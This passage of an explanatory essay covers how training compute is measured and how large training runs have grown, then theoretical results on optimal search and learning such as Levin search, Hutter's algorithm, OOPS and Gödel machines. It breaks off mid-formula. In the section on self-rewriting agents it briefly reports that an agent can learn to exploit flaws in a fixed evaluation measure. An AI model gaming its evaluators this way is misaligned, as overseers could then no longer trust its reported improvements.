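# Is there an optimal way to use computation for learning, and how large can computers and training runs become?

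## What does it mean to use computation well, and what sets the size of a training run?

Machine learning replaces hand-written rules with a procedure that fits a program to data. This fitting takes a very large amount of arithmetic. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks the field's use of computing, estimates that the largest training run it knows of used about 5e26 operations (a 5 followed by 26 zeros). How much learning each operation yields, and whether there is a best method for getting more, are questions for mathematics and for experiments on training. How many operations anyone can obtain depends on chips, electricity, money and time, and therefore on physics and economics.

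### How training works

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Large language models have billions of parameters, and some have trillions. These models take in text as tokens, each roughly a word or part of a word, and output a probability for each possible next token.

Training usually starts from random parameters. The computer runs a batch of text through the network, compares the predictions with the tokens that followed, and combines the errors into a single number, the loss. It then works backwards through the network to find how a small change in each parameter would change the loss, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. A training run repeats this update on fresh batches, often hundreds of thousands of times. The loss never falls to zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly, so the useful measure is the reducible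 loss, the part above the lowest value any model could reach.

Researchers measure computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications. FLOP/s is the number done per second. Training an ordinary network takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, two for the prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and four for the backward calculation. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives an example that follows this rule, in which a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens of training text takes 7.5e22 FLOP, six times the product of the two numbers. Some newer networks use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction counts in the calculation.

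Training compute means the total FLOP used to train one model. It excludes the experiments that came before, and including them can change how two models compare. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* concludes that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. With experiments included, GPT-5 probably used more, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

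### How much learning each FLOP yields

Suppose an old method needs 1e25 FLOP to reach some level of performance and a new one gets there with 1e24. The new method has an efficiency gain of ten. Researchers then credit a run of 1e24 FLOP under the new method with 1e25 FLOP of effective compute, because that is what the old method would have needed. In the definition that Epoch AI gives in an essay on software progress:

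effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

The two questions are connected because a developer can raise effective compute either by finding a better method or by buying more FLOP. A tenfold gain in the method's efficiency raises effective compute as much as a tenfold increase in FLOP.

The efficiency gain is a ratio between two methods, so it depends on which method is the reference, and it can also change with the size of the run. Hans Gundlach and his co-authors compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that it displaced. Epoch AI reports that the transformer's advantage was 6.3 times at 1e15 FLOP and 26 times at 3e16 FLOP. The two curves of loss against compute have different slopes, so the horizontal distance between them, which is the efficiency gain, widens as compute increases. A single figure for the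 transformer's advantage is therefore of little use without the scale at which it was measured.

The ratio also depends on the task. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b does far better than the company's 2020 model GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with about the same training compute. Some of that improvement may come from training aimed at similar tests, in which case the gain would be smaller on another task. If the old method cannot reach the required performance at any scale, the ratio is undefined.

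Distillation, the training of a small model on the outputs of a large one, makes it harder still to count the compute behind a model. DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, the larger language model BERT, and took about 3% as much compute to train. That is an apparent efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold, but it leaves out the compute used to train BERT, which had to come first. As Epoch AI points out, distillation can reproduce existing abilities with little compute, but it doesn't provide a way to reach higher ones. Whether to count the teacher's training compute therefore depends on the purpose of the comparison. A firm trying to build the best model in the world has to include it, though a firm copying a competitor's model can reasonably leave it out.

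Effective compute is still the most useful common measure. It works best for comparing two similar methods at a stated scale on a stated task, and becomes steadily less reliable as the methods get further apart in time and design.

### How many FLOP a run can have

The size of a run follows from an identity:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak rate that the run achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and because hardware failures force the run to restart. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 chips with a peak of 1e15 FLOP/s each, roughly the speed of NVIDIA's H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, perform 4e19 FLOP/s. Over ninety days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the run uses about 3e26 FLOP.

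The same calculation lets outsiders estimate a run they cannot observe. The European Commission's guidelines for its AI Act (2025) include a hardware-based approach among the ways to estimate training compute, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) presents it alongside the estimate based on parameters and data. In one of the Commission's worked examples, 370,000 chip-hours on H100s amount to 6.5e23 FLOP, which implies utilisation of just under 50%.

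Two training runs with equal FLOP counts may not have done equal work, because their operations can differ in precision. An H100 has a peak rate of about 1e15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and about 2e15 on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can therefore report up to twice the FLOP from the same chips in the same time.

Counting chips and seconds directs attention to the supply of chips, the links between them and the patience of the developer. Two other ways of writing the identity bring out different limits:

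training compute = FLOP per joule × joules

training compute = FLOP per dollar × dollars

Epoch AI has estimated all three forms for Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Its training took an estimated 246 million H100-hours, 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and $490 million. The chip-hours equal about 114,000 H100s running for 90 days. At full speed they would have produced 8.9e26 FLOP, so the estimated total of 5e26 implies a high utilisation of about 56%. Perhaps xAI ran its chips unusually well or did part of the work in lower precision, but Epoch AI also warns that its estimates of FLOP and chip-hours rest largely on vague public statements by the company, so either could be off.

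310 gigawatt-hours is about 1.1e15 joules, which works out to 4.5e11 FLOP per joule. An H100 at its rated maximum of 700 watts would in principle deliver 1.4e12, three times as much. Part of the shortfall comes from the utilisation just described. Much of the rest comes from electricity that never reaches the chips. Epoch AI assumes that other hardware, such as network switches, roughly doubles the power draw, and that cooling and power conversion add a further fifth. This form of the identity separates the amount of arithmetic done per joule, which physics and engineering limit, from the number of joules a site can supply during the run.

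A dollar buys about 1e18 FLOP, assuming a rental price of around $2 per H100-hour. A second calculation, based on the purchase price of the hardware plus electricity, gives the same total of $490 million. Electricity accounts for $25 million to $62 million of that, or 5% to 13%, at the assumed price of 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. A developer may therefore be able to afford far more energy than it can get connected, so energy can be what limits a training run even when it is a small share of the cost.

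### What "optimal" can mean

People may mean different things by the optimal way to use computation. The most ambitious meaning is a method that no other method beats on any learning problem. Showing that such a method exists would require a proof, because experiments can't cover all possible methods and problems.

Engineers usually use a much narrower standard, calling a run compute-optimal if it gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute within one training method. This mostly depends on how the compute is divided between more parameters and more tokens. A compute-optimal run can still be a poor use of computation. For example, a transformer would need only a small fraction of the FLOP to match the loss of a compute-optimal LSTM.

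A company buying computation wants a useful product by a certain date at a tolerable cost. It has to pay to run the model as well as to train it, so it may prefer a smaller model than the one with the lowest loss. It may also stop training early. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI could have scaled up GPT-5's training further but probably chose not to, because this would have taken more time and it faced market pressure. An engineer would say this gave up performance, but it may well have been the right decision for the company at the time.

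An answer in one of these senses need not settle the others. Even if someone proved that no universally best method exists, engineers could still find the best way to divide a budget, and neither result would show how much a company should spend.

### The size of training runs in 2026

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models, the largest of their time, has grown about 5 times a year since 2020. That is a doubling every 5.2 months and a factor of roughly 10,000 in all. The 90% interval for the rate is 4 to 6 times a year, a difference that compounds quickly. Three years of growth give a factor of 64 at the lower rate and 216 at the higher. Individual models scatter around the trend. Epoch AI estimates 2.1e25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 5e26 for Grok 4, released 28 months later, which is growth of just under 4 times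 a year.

The identity lets us divide the growth among its factors. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* reports a breakdown by Epoch AI for frontier models since 2018: each year, the number of chips grew by a factor of about 1.7, the length of runs by 1.5 and the speed of each chip by 1.4. Together these give a factor of 3.6 a year, which is below the fivefold trend, but the breakdown covers a longer period. Utilisation contributed little, rising by a factor of about 1.1 a year among the 22 models for which Epoch AI had figures. It cannot exceed 100%, so a developer at 40% can gain at most another factor of 2.5. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs. Run length has no arithmetical limit, but developers will not wait indefinitely for a run to finish.

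Most of the growth in training runs has come from bigger budgets, and a smaller part from cheaper computation. Training costs have grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year, according to Epoch AI, and since 2023 the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by a factor of about 1.49 a year. Multiplied together, these imply that the computation used in a training run grows by a factor of about 5.2 a year, which is close to the observed trend, though the periods do not match exactly.

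Grok 4 had the largest published estimate of training compute in September 2025, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), which asked forecasters whether anyone would pass 1e27 FLOP before June 2027. A year later Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run. Developers of closed models, which outsiders can use but not download, have mostly stopped publishing the information needed to estimate their training compute, so the unchanged record doesn't show that growth has stopped. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined 62 selected systems and found a figure for training compute for all 35 open ones but only 8 of the 27 closed ones. None of the closed models from 2026 in his sample had a figure. He describes the sample as an audit and not a census, but *The 2025 Foundation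 Model Transparency Index* (2025) found a similar lack of disclosure. Of the 14 companies it scored, only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute of their final training runs, and the companies thought to use the most disclosed the least. The index's guidance, which *What Carries Forward?* (2026) reproduces, calls for only one significant figure, covering every stage of the final model's training.

When a developer doesn't disclose a model's training compute, estimators can infer it from the model's test scores. Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute was known, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average and by a factor of 4.6 for DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model. Epoch doesn't apply the method to reasoning models, which include most leading models of 2026. These models use extra computation while answering, so their scores may not follow the usual relationship with training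 compute. Estimates inferred from performance also can't be used to measure how efficiently a model turned compute into performance, because the reasoning would be circular.

Estimates for 2026 are informed guesses. *My picture of the present in AI* assumes 200,000 H100s, or the equivalent in Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, running in 8-bit arithmetic for three months at 40% utilisation. That gives 1.3e27 FLOP, and the article considers about 1e27 reasonable for Anthropic's Claude Mythos and for an OpenAI model code-named Spud. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites a similar speculation for Mythos and judges that 1e27 would be roughly on Epoch AI's trend, but reports finding no reliable estimates for recent models.

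Less is publicly known about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that the company called the training run its largest ever and said it used more than 100,000 GPUs (chips of the H100's general type) at its Stargate site in Texas. This gives a lower bound on the number of chips but doesn't determine the other factors in the identity. If the chips had a peak of 2.5e15 FLOP/s and ran for 90 days at 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them would have done about 8e26 FLOP. Twice as many chips running for twice as long would have done four times that.

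## Is there a fastest algorithm for every problem?

Proofs in theoretical computer science come close to establishing a universally best method. For a very wide class of problems, there are explicit algorithms that take at most a fixed multiple of the time of any rival, including rivals that nobody has discovered yet. That multiple is usually far too large for the algorithms to be practical on any computer, and much of the later work tries to reduce it. There are also problems for which no program is the fastest.

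### Levin's universal search

In 1973 Leonid Levin, a Soviet mathematician, described a method for problems whose answers are easy to check. Factoring a large number is an example, since the factors are hard to find but you can check them quickly by multiplying them together. Some learning problems are also like this. Suppose you want a small neural network that misclassifies fewer than 1% of a given set of images. You can check a candidate by running it on the images and counting the mistakes.

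Levin search runs every possible program at once. Programs are strings of bits, so a computer can list them all, starting with the shortest. A program of l bits receives a fraction 2^-l of the computing time, so a 10-bit program gets one step in every 1,024. By the Kraft inequality, these shares add up to no more than 100% as long as no program in the chosen language is the beginning of a longer one. Whenever a program produces an output, the computer checks whether the output solves the problem, and it stops at the first correct answer.

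Suppose a program of l bits solves the problem in t steps, including the check. The search gives that program one of every 2^l steps, so the search finishes within about 2^l × t steps, or sooner if another program succeeds first.

An ordinary computer has to switch between programs, which takes a little more computation. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) describes a version that works in rounds, with budgets of 2 steps, then 4, then 8 and so on. In a round with budget T, the computer runs each program from the start for T × 2^-l steps. The rounds take less than 2T steps in total, where T is the last budget. If the successful program's share of the last round is exactly the t steps it needs, then T = 2^l × t, and the total is below 2^(l+1) × t, which is Chedid's bound. If its share of the previous round fell just short of t, T can be nearly twice as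 large, and the total can approach 2^(l+2) × t. This extra factor of two or four is small compared with 2^l.

The factor 2^l depends on the program but not on the size of the input, so if the best program's time grows with the square of the input's length, the time of Levin search does too. Computer scientists usually compare algorithms by how fast their running time grows and ignore constant multipliers. By that standard, no algorithm beats Levin search on problems whose answers can be checked quickly. These include NP-complete problems, such as many scheduling puzzles, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. If one exists, Levin search already solves every solvable case efficiently in the theoretical sense, even though nobody has identified that algorithm.

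In practice, the multiplier 2^l makes the bound on the search too large to be useful, even for short programs. A program of 1,000 bits is 125 bytes long, about the length of a sentence, and its multiplier is about 1.07e301. If the program itself would finish in a microsecond, the bound on the search is about 1e295 seconds, while the universe is about 4e17 seconds old.

Since the search takes about 2^l × t steps, a natural measure of a problem's difficulty is the smallest possible value of l + log₂ t. *The program is still there* (2026) defines this measure for the task of producing a particular string, where it is called Levin complexity, or Kt. Adding one bit to the program increases the difficulty as much as doubling its running time, so long programs are much harder to find than slow ones.

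### Hutter's algorithm

Levin search needs a quick way to check answers, and it multiplies the running time by an enormous number. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes an algorithm that avoids both problems by searching for proofs as well as programs.

The user supplies a formal specification of the problem, for instance a slow program p* that gives the right answers. Hutter's algorithm, which he calls M, then runs three processes side by side:

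- One process gets 10% of the time and lists all proofs in a formal logical system. Whenever a proof establishes that some program p gives the same output as p* on every input, and that p never takes longer than a bound t_p, the process adds the pair to a list.
- Another process also gets 10%. It calculates what each bound on the list comes to for the input at hand and keeps track of the lowest.
- The remaining 80% goes to running the program with the lowest bound so far. The process runs it for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, starting afresh each time, and switches whenever a program with a lower bound turns up.

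Hutter's theorem is that, for every program p with such a proof and every input x,

time of M on x ≤ 5 × t_p(x) + d_p × (time to compute t_p(x)) + c_p

The constants d_p and c_p depend on p but not on x. Nobody needs to know p, its time bound or the proofs in advance. Restarting with doubled budgets can multiply the running time by up to 4, and the process that does the running gets 80% of the time, so the factor is 4 / 0.8 = 5. Giving this process a larger share could lower the factor to any value above 4, but would make the two constants larger. In *The New AI* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose group Hutter worked in at the time, put the factor at 1 + ε, meaning as close to 1 as one likes. Hutter's 2002 paper does not reach a factor that low.

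Hutter's example is matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in training a neural network. The textbook method for two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ steps, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found one whose time grows as n^2.81. There may be an undiscovered method that takes d × n² log n steps for some constant d. If there is, and if its correctness and speed are provable, M already multiplies matrices in at most 5d × n² log n steps plus a constant. Hutter argued that Levin search can't guarantee this speed because, as far as he knew, checking a product took about as long as the best known way of computing it.

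The theorem covers problems with a formal specification, and the factor of 5 applies where a program has a provable time bound that is quick to calculate, as in computing the digits of π or solving combinatorial puzzles. Some exact methods, such as those for the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities), lack good time bounds that are quick to calculate, and for them the factor rises from 5 to 5 + d_p. The theorem doesn't help with poorly specified problems, which include much of what people want from AI, since nobody has a formal specification of a useful answer or a well-written essay. A developer can specify a training loss exactly, but a low loss on known data doesn't by itself determine how a learner should predict new data. A separate theory, Solomonoff induction, addresses that problem.

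### Problems with no fastest program

Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some problems have no fastest program, even if constant factors are ignored. For any computable degree of speed-up, however extreme, there is a problem for which every program has an alternative that is faster by that degree on all but finitely many inputs. With an exponential speed-up, if one program takes t(x) steps on input x, another takes at most about log t(x). A third program improves on the second in the same way, and so on without end. This is possible because each program may need larger inputs than the last before it becomes faster, so only a limited number of the improvements apply to any particular input. Blum constructed these problems for the proof, and no algorithm can produce the complete sequence of faster and faster programs.

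This is consistent with Hutter's theorem, which guarantees that M is within a constant factor only of programs that its logical system can prove correct. If the system proves nothing false, M gives the right answers on one of Blum's problems. By Blum's theorem, there is then another correct program q whose time, on all large inputs, is at most about the logarithm of M's time. If the system contained a proof that q is correct, M would eventually find it, and by Hutter's theorem M's time would be at most a constant multiple of q's time, plus a constant. M's time would then be at most a constant multiple of its own logarithm, plus a constant, which is impossible once the times are large enough. The system therefore contains no proof that q is correct.

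M covers any program q that has a correctness proof, even without a separate proof of a time bound, because Hutter lets every program serve as its own time bound. A second program can run q and count the steps, and the count is by definition a correct bound. This bound is slow to calculate, so the factor grows to 5 + d_q, but that is still a constant for any one program q. The only correct programs M leaves out are those whose correctness the system cannot prove.

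So Hutter's theorem compares M only with programs that have correctness proofs, while Blum's compares each program with all correct programs. Stronger axioms would allow correctness proofs for some of the excluded programs, but the same argument applies to any sound set of axioms. M itself cannot be proved correct within the system. Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to Hutter that such a proof would also prove the system's consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

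In Blum's sequence, the faster programs keep getting longer. But Hutter showed that among programs with correctness proofs, a single program can be both the fastest, up to the terms in his theorem, and among the shortest. This program is M with the shortest provably correct program inserted as its specification, so it is longer than that shortest program by only a fixed number of bits.

### The size of the constants

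Hutter replaced Levin's huge multiplier with a factor of 5 and moved the cost into the additive terms. The paper gives formulas for both:

d_p = 40 × 2^(length of p + length of t_p)

c_p = 40 × 2^(length of the proof + 1) × O(length of the proof squared)

The O() hides another constant that depends on the logical system. If that constant is about 1, a 1,000-bit proof gives a c_p of about 9e308. Real proofs would be longer, because the last line has to contain the program and its time bound in full. The factor of 5 becomes the main part of the bound only when the best program needs more than 1e308 steps. The theorem still holds for inputs that a real computer could handle, but it gives no useful information about speed on them.

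Hutter admitted that his bounds on the constants were tremendous. In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Schmidhuber wrote that "constants beyond 2^500 do not even make sense within this universe" (2^500 is about 3e150), and that one may view both algorithms as academic exercises. He also quoted Levin: "Only math nerds would consider 2^500 finite." In *2006*, an essay on the history and prospects of AI, Schmidhuber (2007) wrote that Hutter's algorithm was "not quite" the holy grail of computer science, because of the additive constant.

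Blind search can find only very short programs, even with as much computation as the largest training run. Training Grok 4 took an estimated 5e26 operations. Counting one FLOP as one step, that would let Levin search find a program that runs for a million steps only if the program is at most about 68 bits long, which is under nine bytes. A thousand times more computation would raise that limit by about ten bits.

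The bounds are upper limits, so a cleverer search could in principle do much better. The proven lower limits are weak. *The program is still there* cites one from 2024, in which Brandt proved that no program can decide, in time proportional to the length of the input, whether a string's Levin complexity is below a given value. This leaves room for algorithms vastly faster than exponential search.

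Hutter hoped that better theorem provers would shrink his constants, since they would not have to go through all proofs in order. He also suggested, more speculatively, special forms of proof that a computer can check exponentially faster. Chedid claims to remove the exponential constants altogether, with a running time of at most O(length of the proof squared) × t_p, but the derivation assumes that the search stops before its budget exceeds t_p. The algorithm gives a proof of length L only a fraction 2^-L of each round, so it can't write the proof down until the budget has passed 2^L. The running time therefore still includes an exponential constant, which the derivation leaves out because of its assumption.

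Another hope was to make programs shorter by choosing a better programming language. Saving 10 bits makes the search about a thousand times faster. Levin proposed a specific language, believing that the unavoidable constant might be no more than several tens of bits. According to *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025), nobody seems to have ever used his version for any practical or theoretical purpose. John Tromp later shortened a universal program, one that can run any other, to only 425 bits in a very compact language, but 2^425 is still about 9e127.

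Sharing time among candidates works well when there are few of them. Schmidhuber notes that a programmer who can't tell which of two search methods will be faster can run both in parallel and take at most twice as long as the faster one would alone. He and his colleagues used restricted forms of Levin search on machine-learning problems in the 1990s. Hutter called these problems "rather difficult", while Schmidhuber described them as toy problems that traditional methods could not solve.

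### Reusing earlier solutions

People rarely solve a problem from scratch, and in 1985 Ray Solomonoff proposed that machines should also build on what they had already solved. A program is shorter if it can call an earlier solution by a short reference instead of containing it in full, and each bit saved halves the search.

Schmidhuber turned this into a working system, the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS), which he first described in 2002. The user supplies a set of instructions and a probability for each, and the probability of a program is the product of the probabilities of its instructions. OOPS gives each program a share of time in proportion to this probability. When it solves a problem, it stores the solution permanently. For the next problem, it spends half its time on extensions of the latest successful program and half on new programs, which may call, copy or edit any stored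 solution. A program can also change the probabilities of the instructions that come after it, so OOPS can find better ways to search as well as better solutions.

OOPS is optimal in a different sense from Levin search. If a solution has probability P and takes k steps, a perfectly "bias-optimal" searcher would find it within k/P steps. Schmidhuber shows that OOPS needs at most 8k/P, ignoring some hardware overhead. One factor of two comes from splitting the time between extensions and new programs, another from doubling the time limit, and a third from resetting the memory after each failed attempt. Unlike a statement about growth rates, this bound has no huge hidden constant. But if the starting probabilities make the solution very unlikely, even a perfect searcher that starts from them may be impractically slow, and OOPS can take up to eight times as long.

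Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n - 1 moves, more than a billion for 30 disks. In a week on a personal computer, OOPS couldn't get beyond three disks. Schmidhuber then started it on a simpler task, writing n ones followed by n twos. It found a general solution to that task in about 0.3 days, and two or three days later it had a general program for the Hanoi puzzle, which it applied to every size up to 30 disks.

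The Hanoi program has ten instructions. The first three raise the probability of the instructions used in the solution to the earlier task, and the other seven solve the puzzle. The whole program had a probability of 9.3e-11, whereas the seven essential instructions without this boost had a probability of 4.5e-14, and the search would have taken years. Schmidhuber estimates that the boost made the search about a thousand times faster.

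The experiment shows that reuse can work, but the result depended heavily on how Schmidhuber set it up. He chose the training task and raised the probability of useful instructions beforehand. He calculates that if the language had contained only the seven instructions used in the puzzle-solving part, that part would have had a probability of 1.2e-6, over ten thousand times higher than the complete program had after training. OOPS cannot devise a helpful series of easier tasks, and a badly chosen series can take longer than the final task alone. It must also be able to undo the effects of failed attempts, which is possible in a simulation but often not with a physical robot.

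Even with perfect reuse, the new part of each solution must be short. Using a theoretical limit on how fast matter can compute, Schmidhuber estimates that a machine with the mass of the Sun might find an additional 200 bits of program in a minute, if the program runs for 1e20 steps. An additional 300 bits could not be found for centuries.

In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) apply the same reasoning to language models that work through a problem step by step. They consider tasks with a checker, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. Brute force can in principle solve any such task that has a solution, so training is valuable for the time it saves. They show that the logarithm of the largest possible speed-up equals the algorithmic information that the training data share with the solution, which is roughly the number of bits by which the data shorten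 its description. If the data supply 900 bits of a 1,000-bit solution, the search can become 2^900 times faster. The remaining 100 bits still multiply the search time by about 1e30, so nearly all of the solution has to come from the data. The theorem doesn't show how close an actual training run comes to the largest possible speed-up.

Levin Tree Search is a more practical descendant of Levin's idea. It searches for a sequence of moves using a learned policy, which assigns a probability to each possible move, and it examines positions in increasing order of depth divided by probability. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) gives a bound of 1 + d/π on the number of positions examined to reach a solution at depth d, where π is the probability the policy gives that solution. For a solution 20 moves deep, the bound is about 166 positions if the policy gives each correct move a 90% chance,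 and about 20 trillion if it gives each of four possible moves an equal chance. The improvement comes almost entirely from the policy, and the bound doesn't provide a way to learn a good one.

### The Gödel machine

OOPS can improve how it searches, but its basic procedure is fixed, as are Levin's and Hutter's. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposed a program that can rewrite all of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites. The program starts with an ordinary problem solver, possibly a poor one, and a proof searcher. The searcher's axioms describe the hardware, the program's initial code and whatever the designer knows about the environment. They also define a utility function, such as the expected total reward over the machine's remaining lifetime, taking into account the computation it uses.

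The proof searcher generates possible rewrites of the machine's code, each paired with an attempted proof. It looks for a proof that making the rewrite now has higher expected utility than leaving the code alone and continuing to search. When it finds one, the machine carries out the rewrite.

The machine accepts the first rewrite that it can prove is better than continuing to search. The proof must account for the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so this rule is not as greedy as it might seem. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem states that if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine makes is optimal in this sense.

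The theorem applies only to rewrites the machine makes, so a Gödel machine that never finds a proof satisfies the theorem without improving. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove, either because the axioms are too weak or because time runs out. He cites Blum's theorem on this point.

Schmidhuber argues that Levin's and Hutter's algorithms can never escape their constant slowdowns, which are "typically" far above 10^1000, whereas a Gödel machine could prove that a faster proof searcher is worth having and install it. This is possible in principle, but the machine has to find the first such proof with its original searcher, which is a form of Levin search and has the same kind of constant slowdown. The advantage therefore depends on whether useful rewrites have short proofs. Schmidhuber gives cases where they plausibly do, such as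 doubling the speed of a subroutine with negligible overhead, or abandoning a long set-up phase to press a lever that gives a reward every time, but neither of these is much like discovering a better way to train a neural network.

Recent systems still rewrite themselves but no longer rely on proofs. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) calls the proof requirement impractical and replaces it with tests of whether each new version performs better. Its agent writes software using a fixed language model and edits its own code around that model. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), the agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on a subset of SWE-bench, a test of real software problems. Liu and colleagues reported 78.3% in 2026 for a later system, but they used a different subset and language model, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

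These gains are substantial, but a better score doesn't show that a rewrite was the best available, or even that the system chose it for a good reason. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) points out that the reported results compare the beginning and end of a run, which can't show whether any single edit addressed the failure that prompted it. Trying many edits and keeping the ones that happen to help could also raise the score.

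*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) offers a weaker guarantee. Its system accepts a rewrite only if the rewrite passes a statistical test, and all the tests share one fixed allowance for error. If the tests are valid, the chance of ever accepting a rewrite that brings no improvement stays below a limit the user sets. A stricter limit means more testing and more missed improvements. So far, the evidence comes from numerical and synthetic experiments.

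The guarantee covers only the measure that the user specifies. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) criticises earlier systems for keeping this measure fixed, because an agent can learn to exploit the measure's flaws. Its method lets the evaluators change along with the agents, but accepts a new evaluator only after checking it against known correct answers, so it works only where such answers are available.

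## Is there a best possible learner?

The algorithms of Levin and Hutter need a problem with a definite right answer, but a learner has to use data it has seen to predict data it hasn't. Many rules fit any finite set of observations, and they make different predictions about the next one, so a learner must prefer some rules to others. A mathematical theory describes an ideal preference, which provably leads to few errors. But no computer can run the ideal predictor, and under standard assumptions in cryptography, there are simple patterns that no learner can find in a reasonable time.

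### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose a learner has to work out an unknown rule that takes two bits as input and gives one bit as output. There are four possible inputs (00, 01, 10 and 11) and 16 possible rules. The table lists all 16, each written as its outputs for the four inputs in that order.

| Outputs for 00 and 01 | 10 → 0, 11 → 0 | 10 → 0, 11 → 1 | 10 → 1, 11 → 0 | 10 → 1, 11 → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
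| 0 and 0 | 0000 | 0001 | 0010 | 0011 |
| 0 and 1 | 0100 | 0101 | 0110 | 0111 |
| 1 and 0 | 1000 | 1001 | 1010 | 1011 |
| 1 and 1 | 1100 | 1101 | 1110 | 1111 |

If the training data show an output of 0 for 00 and 1 for 01, only the rules in the second row are still possible. One of them is 0110, which outputs 1 when the two bits differ. A learner that chooses this rule predicts 1 for 10 and 0 for 11. It gets both right if the true rule is 0110, both wrong if it is 0101, and one right in each of the other two cases. Across the four rules, four of its eight predictions are correct. Any other pair of predictions gets the same score, because for each unseen input, two of the four rules output 1 and two output 0.

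David Wolpert proved a general version of this result in 1996. According to *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023), it shows that every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples if all yes-or-no problems are equally likely. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the error rate for any number of labels. With ten labels it is 90%, the same as for random guessing. A larger training set doesn't help, because the labels of seen examples carry no information about the labels of unseen ones.

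Another version of the theorem doesn't depend on averages. For every learner, there is a task on which it probably does badly from limited training data, while some other learner does perfectly. So no learner can be optimal in the strongest sense, where no other learner beats it on any problem. One learner might still be best, or nearly so, on the kinds of problems that people actually have.

### Simple rules and real data

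Treating all rules as equally likely is a stronger assumption than it seems, because it implies that the rule to be learned almost certainly has no pattern. With ten input bits, there are 1,024 possible inputs and 2^1024 possible yes-or-no rules. Fewer than 2^100 programs are shorter than 100 bits, so they can describe less than one in 10^278 of those rules.

Kolmogorov complexity makes this idea precise. The complexity K(x) of a string of bits x is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that prints x and stops. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, and so do the first million binary digits of π, because short programs print them. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. Among strings of any given length, at most one in 500,000 can be printed by a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string.

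A classifier that predicts labels well can also compress them, since you can store the classifier and a short code for what it leaves uncertain. Goldblum and colleagues used this to give their own proof that learning from random labels is impossible. Random labels are almost always incompressible, so on a large enough dataset, no classifier of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing, even on the training data.

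They then applied the argument in reverse, using trained neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets, including two standard collections of small images and several tables of business and scientific data. For most of the datasets, the compressed labels took up much less space than a plain list, even counting the network, so they could reject with extremely high confidence the hypothesis that the labels were drawn uniformly at random.

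Their other experiments suggest that neural networks favour simple patterns in general. They turned tables of data, such as records of airline delays, into pictures and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still fitted the correct labels more easily than random ones. The language model GPT-3 gave exponentially higher probabilities to number sequences with short formulas, and larger versions had a stronger preference for them. Even untrained language models, with random parameters, had some preference for simple sequences.

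A short classifier also comes with a guarantee. If it takes K bits to describe and the learner has n training examples, then with 99% probability

error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + √((K ln 2 + ln 100) / 2n)

With 50,000 examples, the last term is about 8 percentage points for a 1,000-bit classifier. For a 100,000-bit classifier it is 83 points, so the guarantee is almost worthless. The formula holds only if the training examples and the new ones are independent draws from the same source, but the source doesn't have to be simple. If the labels are random, the learner won't find a short classifier that fits them.

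The no-free-lunch theorem is true but matters little for most practical problems. The experiments are good evidence that networks have a useful preference for simplicity, but not that this preference is the best possible. People tend to collect datasets in which they expect to find a pattern, so these datasets may be simpler than the world in general.

### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff turned the preference for short programs into a complete method of prediction. Instead of choosing the shortest program that fits the data, it uses all of them. The weight of a string x is

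M(x) = sum of 2^(-length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

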